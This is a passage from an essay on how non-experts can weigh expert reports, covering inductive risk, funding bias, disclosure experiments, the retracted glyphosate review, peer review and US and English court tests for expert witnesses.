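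The idea can be put as a formula. Let a be the cost of treating a chemical as safe when it is harmful, and b the cost of treating it as harmful when it is safe. Someone who wants to minimise the expected cost should treat it as safe only if

P(safe) > a / (a + b).

If calling a harmful chemical safe is as bad as calling a safe one harmful, a probability of safety just over 50% is enough to call a chemical safe. If the first mistake is 99 times as bad as the second, the probability has to exceed 99%. Two toxicologists could therefore agree that a chemical is 95% likely to be safe and still disagree about whether the evidence shows that it is safe, if they weigh the two mistakes differently.

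Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists can just report the probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner argued, however, that a scientist who states a probability of 95% has already accepted a claim on incomplete evidence, namely that the probability is 95%. Even if Rudner is right, Jeffrey's advice is useful to a lay reader. She should ask both experts for their probabilities, because if these are similar, the experts mostly disagree about how bad each possible mistake would be. As Anderson pointed out, scientists have no special expertise in those value judgments.

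If values always influence how scientists weigh evidence, a sponsor might defend any convenient method as a matter of values. Biddle and Leuschner discussed this problem using research on bisphenol A, a chemical whose toxicity is connected with its similarity to human oestrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found a link with harmful effects, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, which made a false alarm less likely but a real harm much easier to miss.

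The philosopher Torsten Wilholt argued that these studies were biased because they broke toxicology's convention of choosing animals that respond to the kind of substance under test. That seems a fair way to distinguish bias from a difference in values, but a lay reader is unlikely to know enough about rat strains to use it.

### When does dissent do harm?

Biddle and Leuschner used inductive risk to explain how some dissent can slow science down. One of their examples is the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that offered scientists $10,000 for work contradicting the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They did not think that the offer was harmful merely because the institute wanted a particular result or had a political agenda. Scientists often expect a particular result, and a desire for money or credit can lead them to try approaches that others neglect.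 Motives are also hard to prove. Instead, they proposed that dissent from a hypothesis impedes the growth of knowledge if it meets four conditions at once:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science. For human-caused climate change, these include floods, droughts and rising seas.
2. The dissenting research violates an established convention of the field. Biddle and Leuschner thought that McIntyre and McKitrick did this when they discarded a pattern without making sure that it was noise.
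3. The dissenting research shows intolerance for producer risks at the expense of public risks. A producer risk is the risk of a mistake that mainly harms industry, such as restricting a harmless chemical. A public risk is the risk of a mistake that mainly harms everyone else, such as permitting a dangerous one.
4. Producer risks and public risks fall largely on different people. Needless limits on emissions would hurt some industries most, while unchecked warming would fall hardest on future generations and people in developing countries.

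Biddle and Leuschner described two kinds of harm to research. Scientists waste time on objections they have already answered. After the hockey stick dispute, Congressman Joe Barton demanded detailed records from Michael Mann, who had helped produce the graph and had to seek legal advice before he replied. Scientists may also become afraid to state their conclusions as strongly as they should. Several studies found that reports by the climate panel had underestimated emissions and sea-level rise, and some of the scientists involved said they had been cautious for fear of attack. Biddle and Leuschner found this worrying, but said further investigation was needed to establish whether the attacks had changed what climate scientists study or how strongly they state their conclusions.

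*On epistemically detrimental dissent*, a reply to Biddle and Leuschner, argues that two of their conditions, severe consequences and outside agendas, are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to do harm. They only make it easier for two other factors, skewed science and effective ways of spreading it to the public, to produce that harm.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argued in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that neither this test nor its rivals can reliably separate harmful from useful dissent. Specialists disagree about what their standards require, and a critic may be right that a standard is bad. People can also reasonably disagree about which risks are acceptable. Anyone who uses such a test to discredit dissenters will therefore sometimes silence a critic who has found a real mistake, and other researchers may keep their doubts to themselves.

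The hockey stick dispute gives some support to both sides. The attacks took up a lot of climate scientists' time. But according to Anderson, when the National Academy of Sciences investigated, it found errors in the original work, though it confirmed the substance of the results.

The four conditions concern harm to research, so a reader can't use them to judge whether a dissenting report is true. Only the second bears directly on the quality of the evidence, and it takes a specialist to apply. The third covers only dissent that favours producers, so it could never apply to someone who, like Radford, thinks a danger is greater than the majority believes.

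### What a non-expert can check

| Subject | What a non-expert can check | What needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Whether the authors publish research in the field | Whether the research is any good |
| Interests | Who paid the authors and who chose them | Whether the interest affected a method or an omission |
| Debate | Whether the authors answer specific objections | Whether the answers are correct |
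| Track record | Whether dated predictions with visible outcomes came true | Whether they were difficult to get right |
| Consensus | Whether surveys exist, and how varied the specialists are | Whether the lines of evidence are separate |
| Methods | Whether the authors share their data and procedures | Whether the procedures break the field's conventions |

A report that fails several of the checks in the middle column deserves little weight as testimony, but a report can pass them all and still be wrong. To judge one that passes, a reader will need help from a specialist with no stake in the dispute. It helps to ask the specialist a narrow question, such as whether a rule for discarding data is normal in the field, because the specialist can answer it without deciding who is right overall.

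A specialist in a neighbouring field may not be qualified to settle a dispute between experts. Two members of Congress commissioned separate reports on the hockey stick graph of past temperatures. Barton, a strong supporter of the fossil fuel industry, chose the statistician Edward Wegman, who worked with two associates, one of them his graduate student. None of the three was an expert in climate science, and according to Biddle and Leuschner they repeated McIntyre and McKitrick's conclusions uncritically. Sherwood Boehlert commissioned a report from the National Academy, which was written by a varied group of climate experts and rigorously peer reviewed. The academy had high confidence that the planet was at its warmest in 400 years, and less confidence in temperature estimates for the centuries before 1600. A reader who knew nothing about principal components could have seen that the academy's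 panel was better placed to judge. The choice would have been much harder if Barton had recruited climate scientists of the same standing and sent their report out for review.

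## Do conflicts of interest bias conclusions, and does disclosure help?

A non-expert can often find out who paid for a report even if she can't follow its methods. How much she should infer from the funding depends on how closely funding and conclusions are correlated. Researchers have measured this in medicine, where groups with different funders study the same questions.

### Reviews of passive smoking

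In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (*JAMA*, 1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 English-language reviews from 1980 to 1995, which they found by searching two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what the study was testing. The assessors and one of the researchers then classified the reviews' conclusions. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they knew that the authors had taken its money or participated in activities it sponsored.

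Thirty-nine of the reviews (37%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Affiliated authors reached this conclusion in 29 of their 31 reviews (94%), and other authors in 10 of their 75 (13%).

In Barnes and Bero's study, the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the others, an odds ratio of about 94. Adjusting for the reviews' quality, topic, year and peer review lowered the ratio to 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is wide partly because only two reviews by affiliated authors reached the opposite conclusion. The BMJ news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported the adjusted ratio as affiliated authors being 88 times more likely to find no harm. That confuses odds with probabilities. Affiliated authors found no harm in 94% of their reviews and the others in 13%, about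 a sevenfold difference.

Scientists now have strong evidence that passive smoking causes disease, so we can apply Bayes' rule to these figures. If passive smoking is harmful, affiliated authors wrongly reported "not harmful" 94% of the time. Even if they would always have reported "not harmful" had it been harmless, the likelihood ratio of their verdict could not exceed 1/0.94, or about 1.07. That is close to the ratio for the imaginary panel whose sponsor picked its members for their views. The same verdict from unaffiliated authors could have had a ratio of up to 7.5.

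A correlation like this can't show that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have sought out researchers who already doubted the danger and invited them to its symposia, which would also produce a high odds ratio. Nor can it show that a particular review is wrong, and ten reviews by authors with no known ties reached the same conclusion. The BMJ reported that three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, so Barnes and Bero may have missed some ties. Books also left out such ties. In *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality* (1992), P. N. Lee argued that passive smoking posed no hazard, and Law (1993) complained in a review that the book did not disclose Lee's consultancy for the tobacco industry.

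A sponsor may have paid for the authors' opinions or chosen authors who already held them. The likelihood ratio is the same either way, but the difference matters a lot to anyone trying to prevent the bias.

### Results and conclusions in drug trials

The association is much weaker in studies of drugs and medical devices. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two thirds of the sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate-quality for results and low-quality for conclusions.

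A trial's conclusions are the researchers' interpretation of the results they measured. Conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). Readers who can follow the numbers should therefore check them against the conclusions, especially if the sponsor sells the product.

Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did as well as others on most of them, such as random assignment of patients, and better on blinding (concealing who received which treatment). Companies might get favourable results in ways these checks don't detect, such as comparing their drug with a weak alternative. They might also pay mainly for trials they expect to succeed, in which case part of the difference would not be bias. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there was an industry bias, but a reader using a quality checklist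 could easily find nothing wrong with a sponsored study.

### How funding can bias a field without corrupting anyone

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argued that a sponsor can bias a whole field by deciding which honest researchers to support. Their example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Cardiologists in the late 1970s disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard measured whether patients survived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

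Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker method and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle, another early enthusiast, found potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. The quicker method gradually became the default, even among researchers without industry money. A large randomised trial then found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had held the same views before he worked with the companies, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

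Holman and Bruner built a computer model, of the same kind as Weatherall and colleagues' simulation, to check that selection alone could do this. Twenty researchers compare two options, A (no drug), which succeeds 50% of the time, and B (the drug), which succeeds 45% of the time. Each researcher's method has its own slight bias, so a few of them see B succeed more often than A. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method flatters B by more than a set amount. From time to time a researcher leaves, and a newcomer learns a method from one of the others:

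P(newcomer learns k's method) = Eₖ / ΣEₙ.

Here Eₖ is the number of trials researcher k runs in each round, and the sum covers all possible teachers. Suppose twenty teachers run 75 trials each, and the company pays for five of them to run 100 more each. The chance that a newcomer learns from one of those five rises from 25% to about 44%.

The simulated groups settled on the better option less often when the company funded research, and even less often when it spent more. Funding had no such effect if everybody used the same method, because the company then had no methods to choose between. When an independent agency supported the most productive researchers, the groups chose the better option even less often, because the company's money had helped make those researchers productive. The agency improved the outcome only if it ignored company-funded trials.

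The model shows that selection could bias a field, but it does not show how often this happens. The researchers in the model also never ask why colleagues with different methods get different results, whereas Lown's group did ask. Still, the heart drug case fits the model well, and it weakens the common defence that a scientist held her opinion before anyone paid her. That may be true, but the sponsor may have paid her because she already held it.

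### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency*. Supporters hope that people who know about a conflict will allow for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) used jars of coins to test whether they do, and Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the details.

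The experimenters assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. In each of six rounds, the advisers examined a jar of money closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30. The estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, received written advice from an anonymous adviser, and earned more if they accurately guessed how much money it held.

In one group, the advisers also earned more if the estimators were accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more the higher the estimators guessed relative to the jar's true value. Estimators in one of these two groups saw a bold, underlined note about this incentive just below the advice, while those in the other weren't told. The advisers also privately wrote down their own best estimates and earned money for accuracy. At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random and paid everyone what they had earned in it,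 plus $7.50.

| What earned the adviser more | Did the estimator know? | Average advice | Advice compared with the adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

Disclosure more than doubled how much advisers exaggerated the jars' value, and Cain and colleagues gave two explanations. Advisers who expect people to discount their advice may inflate it to compensate (strategic exaggeration). They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (moral licensing).

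The estimators did not discount the advice as much as they should have. People find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment Cain described, 112 students answered questions on topics such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be artificially high. The figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

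*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in further experiments. Sunita Sah repeated the work in 2019, and a database of replications lists her replication as successful. But like Cain and colleagues, she found little or no sign that disclosure made recipients less accurate or led them to discount the advice more. The evidence that disclosure can make advisers exaggerate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves recipients worse off.

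Other experiments have found more benefit from disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, replied that these experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Most biased experts believe what they say, so a reader of a real report has less evidence of bias.

Unlike the anonymous students, experts also have reputations to protect. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2021) ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations at stake. They concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Field evidence on doctors is mixed. According to Deck and Tracy, a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs, branded and generic. A 2012 federal law had little effect on average payments from drug companies to doctors, but the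 companies began paying larger sums to fewer doctors.

The main problem with a funding statement is that readers can't tell from it how much to discount a paper's conclusions. Studies like Barnes and Bero's can help, because they measure how often people with a given interest reach a given conclusion. Researchers could do more of these studies if authors disclosed their funding reliably.

### The ghost-written glyphosate review

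In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a safety review of the weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. Its named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, were outside experts, and they concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. They thanked scientists at Monsanto, Roundup's maker, for their support but listed none of them as authors.

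A lawsuit made Monsanto's internal emails public in 2017. In one, an employee suggested that the company write a new paper for outside scientists, who "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", and added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way. *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that researchers and policymakers kept citing the review without criticism, and that it has 614 citations in the Web of Science database. In July 2025 Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who had studied the review's influence, asked the journal to retract it. Martin van den Berg, a co-editor-in-chief, said that nobody had complained to him directly before.

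Van den Berg's retraction of the review appeared online on 29 November 2025, according to *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026). His main reason was that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the review without being named as authors. He also objected that it relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies to rule out cancer, although other studies existed. According to Nestle (2026), a nutrition scholar who reproduced parts of the notice, he was also concerned that Monsanto may have paid the authors without their disclosing it, and that it was unclear how far the company had shaped their conclusions.

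Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, denies that the review was improperly ghost-written and says Monsanto's involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship" (Undark, 2026). In 2017, Williams's medical college found no evidence that he had broken its rules on ghost-writing. Williams, the only surviving author, did not reply to van den Berg.

Borgert and 65 colleagues want the journal to reverse the retraction. They point out that the notice identifies no scientific error. They also say that Monsanto could not give the authors its competitors' confidential studies, a limit the retracted review disclosed, and that later reviewers and regulators who saw all the data reached similar conclusions. In support, they cite a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim, who also signed their editorial. Taylor & Francis, which published that review, is now investigating it, according to Retraction Watch's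 *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). One of Greim's co-authors stands by the review, and Bayer notes that it listed a Monsanto employee as an author.

The emails undermine the review's value as testimony. For 17 years, readers who could not check the toxicology thought they had the judgment of three outside experts, but much of it may have been the manufacturer's. The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer, and van den Berg took no position on whether it does. The World Health Organization's cancer agency called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency maintains that it is unlikely to be a human carcinogen.

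### Should experts declare beliefs and ambitions?

Borgert and colleagues also accused the retraction's supporters of undisclosed ideological bias. Ten of the 66 signatories disclosed work or legal proceedings connected with glyphosate products in the previous five years, but Borgert and colleagues argue in the editorial that the other side has interests too. Some are financial. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which they link to campaigns of litigation against industry, paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's study. Retraction Watch reported that Jason MacLean, who joined Kaurov and Oreskes in calling for further retractions, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate. Ideology is harder to establish, and Borgert and colleagues infer van den Berg's largely from his decision to retract, which is itself in dispute.

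Medical ethicists have argued for years about whether non-financial interests belong in disclosure statements. Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth warned in *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine* (2018) that these interests can also do serious harm. A scientist may find it harder to give up a theory they have defended for thirty years than to give up a consulting fee.

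Bero and Quinn Grundy disagreed in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016), arguing that everyone has beliefs and ambitions, so counting these as conflicts confuses the issue and distracts from money, whose effects researchers have measured. Bero also co-wrote the passive-smoking study and the Cochrane review, so much of the evidence for her argument comes from her own work.

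Nobody keeps a register of beliefs to compare with conclusions, so the lack of comparable measurements for beliefs is weak evidence that they matter less. But Bero and Grundy are right that a very broad category of conflict would be of little use. If every expert has to declare a conflict, the declaration no longer helps readers tell experts apart. A sensible compromise is for experts to declare specific stakes that others can check, such as a position in a campaign group or a published prediction that the report would vindicate, and to leave out general political or moral beliefs.

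### Which remedies should come first?

The best remedy is to stop funders from choosing the authors. Selection alone could explain much of the bias in the heart-drug research, and possibly in the passive-smoking reviews, and none of the other remedies prevents it. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers but chooses its own researchers. The funder must also have no say over publication, or it can suppress reports it dislikes. Whoever picks the authors should also heed Holman and Bruner's warning about rewarding researchers for productivity that a sponsor has paid for.

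The next option is to exclude people with a direct financial stake from the panel. A sponsor can get around this by choosing unpaid experts who already share its views. Exclusion can also deprive the panel of expertise in a field like frontier AI, where many of the people who know the systems best work for the companies that build them.

Recusal is a milder measure, in which experts with a conflict of interest share what they know but stay out of the decision. The World Health Organization's cancer agency lets such experts attend its meetings as invited specialists, but they may not draft text on the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation. The group can still draw on their knowledge, although they can also influence colleagues during the discussion.

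Disclosure is the weakest remedy on its own. It leaves the conflict in place, readers correct for the conflict badly, and disclosure depends on the honesty of the people it is meant to check. It is still necessary, because a panel can't exclude or recuse an expert over an interest that nobody knows about.

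## What do peer review and the courts' tests show about a report?

Peer reviewers examine the work rather than its authors, so they can find a mistake even when nobody knows about the conflict of interest behind it. They can miss other things, such as Monsanto's hidden part in writing the glyphosate review. What readers can infer from the words "peer reviewed" depends mostly on who chose the reviewers and whether those reviewers could change or stop the publication.

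### Reviewing a paper and reviewing an assessment

When a researcher submits a paper to a journal, an editor sends it to a few specialists. They comment on its methods and reasoning and recommend accepting it, rejecting it or asking for revisions. The editor can refuse to publish it. Readers of most journals never see the reviews.

An assessment report may cover thousands of studies, more than any one reviewer knows well. The body that commissioned it also nearly always publishes it in the end, so reviewers can improve the report but can seldom stop it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) deals with this by reviewing its reports in stages:

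1. The authors write a first draft, and any expert may comment on it. An older edition of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* of its reports normally allowed eight weeks for this, and never less than six.
2. The authors answer each comment in writing and produce a second draft, which both experts and governments review.
3. The authors answer the new comments and prepare the final draft. Governments comment on the Summary for Policymakers and then approve it line by line at a meeting.

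Each chapter of an IPCC report has two to four review editors, who take no part in drafting it (IPCC, 2024). They attend the meetings where the authors discuss the comments, check that every substantive comment gets proper consideration, and make sure the text reflects genuine controversies. A dissenter whose comment the authors dismiss may therefore still get a hearing from a review editor. The IPCC also publishes the comments and replies once the report is finished, so outsiders can see how the authors dealt with an objection.

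About 2,000 expert reviewers made more than 140,000 comments on the IPCC's fifth assessment, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*. That is about 170 comments for each of the roughly 830 lead authors and review editors, and authors with that many to answer can mishandle an important one. The fourth assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, although reviewers had questioned the passage.

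The governments that approve the summary also sponsor the IPCC, so this last stage is closer to negotiation than to peer review. For a reader who cares about independence from the sponsor, the chapters deserve more weight than the summary.

### The US government's peer review bulletin

In December 2004, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees US federal agencies for the president, issued a bulletin on peer review, published as the *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005). It requires agencies to have qualified specialists review important scientific information before releasing it. The rules are strictest for "highly influential scientific assessments", which are syntheses of evidence that have large economic effects or are unusually novel or controversial.

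For these assessments, the agency must choose reviewers with the necessary expertise and a balance of scientific perspectives. It must deal with their conflicts of interest, and they must be independent of the agency and have had no part in the draft. It must also publish its instructions to the reviewers, their names, their reports and its own response. OMB added the duty to name reviewers only in the final version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* (2005).

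The bulletin leaves agencies a lot of freedom. The agency whose report is under review may pick the reviewers, and its officials decide whether to publish the report, regardless of what the reviewers think. The rules also cover only information that represents an agency's official view. An agency could therefore publish a report by outside authors, describe the conclusions as theirs alone, and argue that the bulletin doesn't apply. OMB anticipated part of this problem by covering influential outside work that an agency bases its own factual findings on. But the bulletin gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

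The bulletin probably still applies, as OMB does not appear to have withdrawn it. The US health department's report on scientific standards (HHS, 2026) still lists compliance with the Information Quality Act, the law on which OMB based the bulletin. A 2025 presidential order also includes "unbiased peer review" among its principles for federal science, according to the Department of the Interior (2025). These documents don't show how closely agencies follow the bulletin.

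### What do reviewers catch?

Researchers have tested reviewers by planting errors in papers. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial in which 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* were due to receive the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average the reviewers found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers between papers made little difference.

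If each reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing a given error, independently of the others, three reviewers have about a 64% chance of catching it. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. But the counts may understate what reviewers can do. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer in a similar *BMJ* experiment recalled listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable and offering to look for more if the editors wanted.

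Reviewers may also look harder for mistakes when they don't like a result. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes a trial in which 210 reviewers for two surgical journals received one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave its identical methods lower scores.

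Other experiments measured whether reviewers agree. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two separate committees judge the same submissions, about a tenth of the total. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the second and compared the two in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

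| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other did not accept | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees agreed on about three quarters of the papers mainly because both rejected most of them. A second committee would have accepted only about half of the accepted papers. The 2021 figures include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without these, the disagreement rate would be about 27%.

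Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how generously each reviewer marked, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Higher scores predicted more citations seven years later among rejected papers but not among accepted ones, and Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. They also warned that two committees can agree and still be wrong, as they would if both chose papers by the number of references.

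A conference has to choose the most interesting papers for limited places. Reviewers of a report mainly have to judge whether it is sound, so they may agree more often than the NeurIPS committees did. Even so, both kinds of experiment suggest that two or three favourable reviews are weak evidence that a report is right, but that a specific error that a reviewer finds can be strong evidence against it.

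### Review after publication

In May 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a review of medical treatment for minors with gender dysphoria (distress about a mismatch between their sex and their sense of their gender). The review found that the evidence of benefit was very uncertain and the risks were significant. Several major US medical associations criticised it. A reader can follow the dispute about how HHS produced the report without taking a side on the treatment.

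HHS did not name the authors at first. It said that chapters had been peer reviewed but not by whom, according to a CNN story carried by KION. It said it withheld the names to protect the integrity of the process. In Michigan Public's *Health care for transgender children questioned in 400-page Trump administration report* (2025), a spokesperson added that HHS wanted to protect contributors from intimidation. One contributor, the philosopher Alex Byrne, came forward in June. He said that disclosure might have distracted readers from the content or led to professional penalties, Quackenbush recounts in *Why a once-anonymous scholar is now defending the HHS report*.

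In November, HHS named all nine authors and published its *Supplement to Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (2025). The supplement contains seven reviews HHS had invited, with replies to them and to two critiques published in journals. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the Endocrine Society had declined to take part.

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) reviewed the report and objected that readers could not assess its anonymous authors' qualifications or conflicts of interest, and that it did not properly explain how studies were selected and judged. The New York Sun reported that other critics suspected the administration had picked a team certain to reach the conclusion it wanted.

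The replies in the supplement defended the anonymity as an established way to keep reviewers focused on content. They also said that a 174-page appendix described the search for studies, and that the report or the appendix already discussed 12 of the 16 works the APA had suggested. In *We wrote the HHS review on treatment for minors with gender dysphoria*, Abbruzzese, Byrne and colleagues (2025) said that most of them were liberals and that they had worked independently of the administration. They argued that clinicians committed to a treatment are badly placed to judge the evidence for it.

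The reply about methods is fairly convincing. Two Belgian methodologists checked the report's survey of earlier reviews against a standard checklist and found most of its methods well described, though they found no protocol and no statement of funding or competing interests. HHS said that the authors had screened 3,484 articles by criteria set in advance, but outsiders would need a dated protocol to confirm when the criteria were set.

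The defence of anonymity is weaker. Journals can hide authors' names from reviewers because review normally comes before publication. HHS published first, so it could hide the names from reviewers only by hiding them from everyone. HHS acknowledged that one reviewer had commented on earlier drafts and knew some of the names anyway. When HHS later published the authors' interests, five of the nine authors disclosed payments connected with the subject, such as fees for expert testimony or legal consultations.

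Whether HHS selected the authors for their views depends on what it already knew of their opinions on these treatments, not on their party politics. At least one of them, Abbruzzese, had published criticism of the field's founding studies. Readers should therefore give more weight to the methods they can check than to the authors' agreement with one another.

HHS (2025) called the report "peer-reviewed" in its press release. The APA still stands by its criticism, according to Scientific American. The label shows only that reviewers examined the report, so readers have to check the reviews to learn whether the reviewers approved of it.

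### Why so much work on AI risk has no formal review

Many researchers post their papers online as preprints, before any reviewer has approved them. Formal review is slow for a field where developers release new models every few months. At NeurIPS in 2021, decisions came four months after the submission deadline.

AI companies publish much of the evidence about their own models in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the results of safety tests. A company usually publishes the card when it releases the model. Outside specialists can comment on the reasoning, but they often can't repeat the tests without access to unreleased versions of the model and internal records.

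Other arguments appear on forums or in newsletters, as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on the probability of an AI catastrophe did. Writers there can get replies within hours and can publish speculative arguments that few journals would accept.

Public criticism can serve some of the purposes of peer review. It may involve many more readers than the three or so who typically review a paper, and it continues after publication. Outsiders prompted the retraction of the glyphosate review 25 years after it appeared. Critics can also publish their objections in full, so readers can see whether the authors answer them. An unreviewed essay with a detailed public exchange beneath it may have been tested more rigorously than a journal paper with three confidential reviews.

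But public criticism doesn't guarantee that anyone competent has read the work. If nobody objects to a forum post, it may be sound, or specialists may have ignored it. OMB refused to treat public comment as a substitute for peer review because some experts, especially the most knowledgeable, may not submit comments. The same problem applies when comments are invited on a finished report, as the Energy Department did for its 2025 climate report. Critics also can't find mistakes in withheld data.

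### How US courts test a minority expert

Judges often have to decide whether to hear an expert whom most of the field would reject, and they are usually novices in Goldman's sense. In US federal courts they apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party that calls a qualified expert must show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
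- it is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

A 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule and tightened the last condition, because some judges had been leaving juries to decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly.

The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. Published studies of human populations had not shown that it did, so the families' experts relied on animal experiments, chemical comparisons and a reanalysis of the human data. At the time, many courts admitted only methods that the relevant field generally accepted, which made it hard for a dissenter to get evidence from a new method admitted.

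The Supreme Court replaced that test with a more flexible one. A judge may consider whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. No single factor is decisive. The court observed that some sound ideas are too new to have been published, so an expert with a minority view can still testify if the method is good enough.

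When the case returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the judges also asked whether the experts' opinions grew out of research done independently of the lawsuit or were formed in order to testify. Experts who had formed their opinions for the case needed other objective evidence that their methods were sound, such as publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The families' experts had neither independent research nor publications on Bendectin, and the families lost. The court made an exception for forensic fields such as fingerprint analysis, where researchers work with trials in mind.

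A reader of a commissioned report can likewise ask whether its authors had done relevant research before the sponsor approached them. This helps to identify opinions formed to suit the sponsor. It doesn't help to identify cases where a sponsor chose researchers whose earlier, independent work already suited it, as the heart-drug companies did.

Losing in court doesn't show that a dissenter is wrong about a danger, either. The families had to prove that Bendectin had probably caused these particular injuries. If exposure multiplies a risk by R, and the extra cases are all additional to those that would have happened anyway, the probability that it caused a given exposed person's injury is

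(R − 1) / R.

A drug causes more than half of the injuries among people who take it only if it more than doubles their risk, and the appeals court required evidence that this drug had done so. A drug that raised the risk by half would have caused a third of the injuries. A regulator might still ban such a drug, but none of the injured people could have won in court on those statistics alone.

### The English duty of independence

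English courts put more emphasis on how experts behave. In *The Ikarian Reefer* (1993), insurers claimed that a ship's owners had destroyed it deliberately. The judge, Peter Cresswell, set out the duties of expert witnesses. Their evidence should be independent work, uninfluenced by the demands of the lawsuit, and they should never act as advocates. They must state their assumptions, consider facts that count against their conclusion, and say when a question falls outside their expertise or when they have too little data to give more than a provisional opinion. If they change their minds, they must tell the other side promptly.

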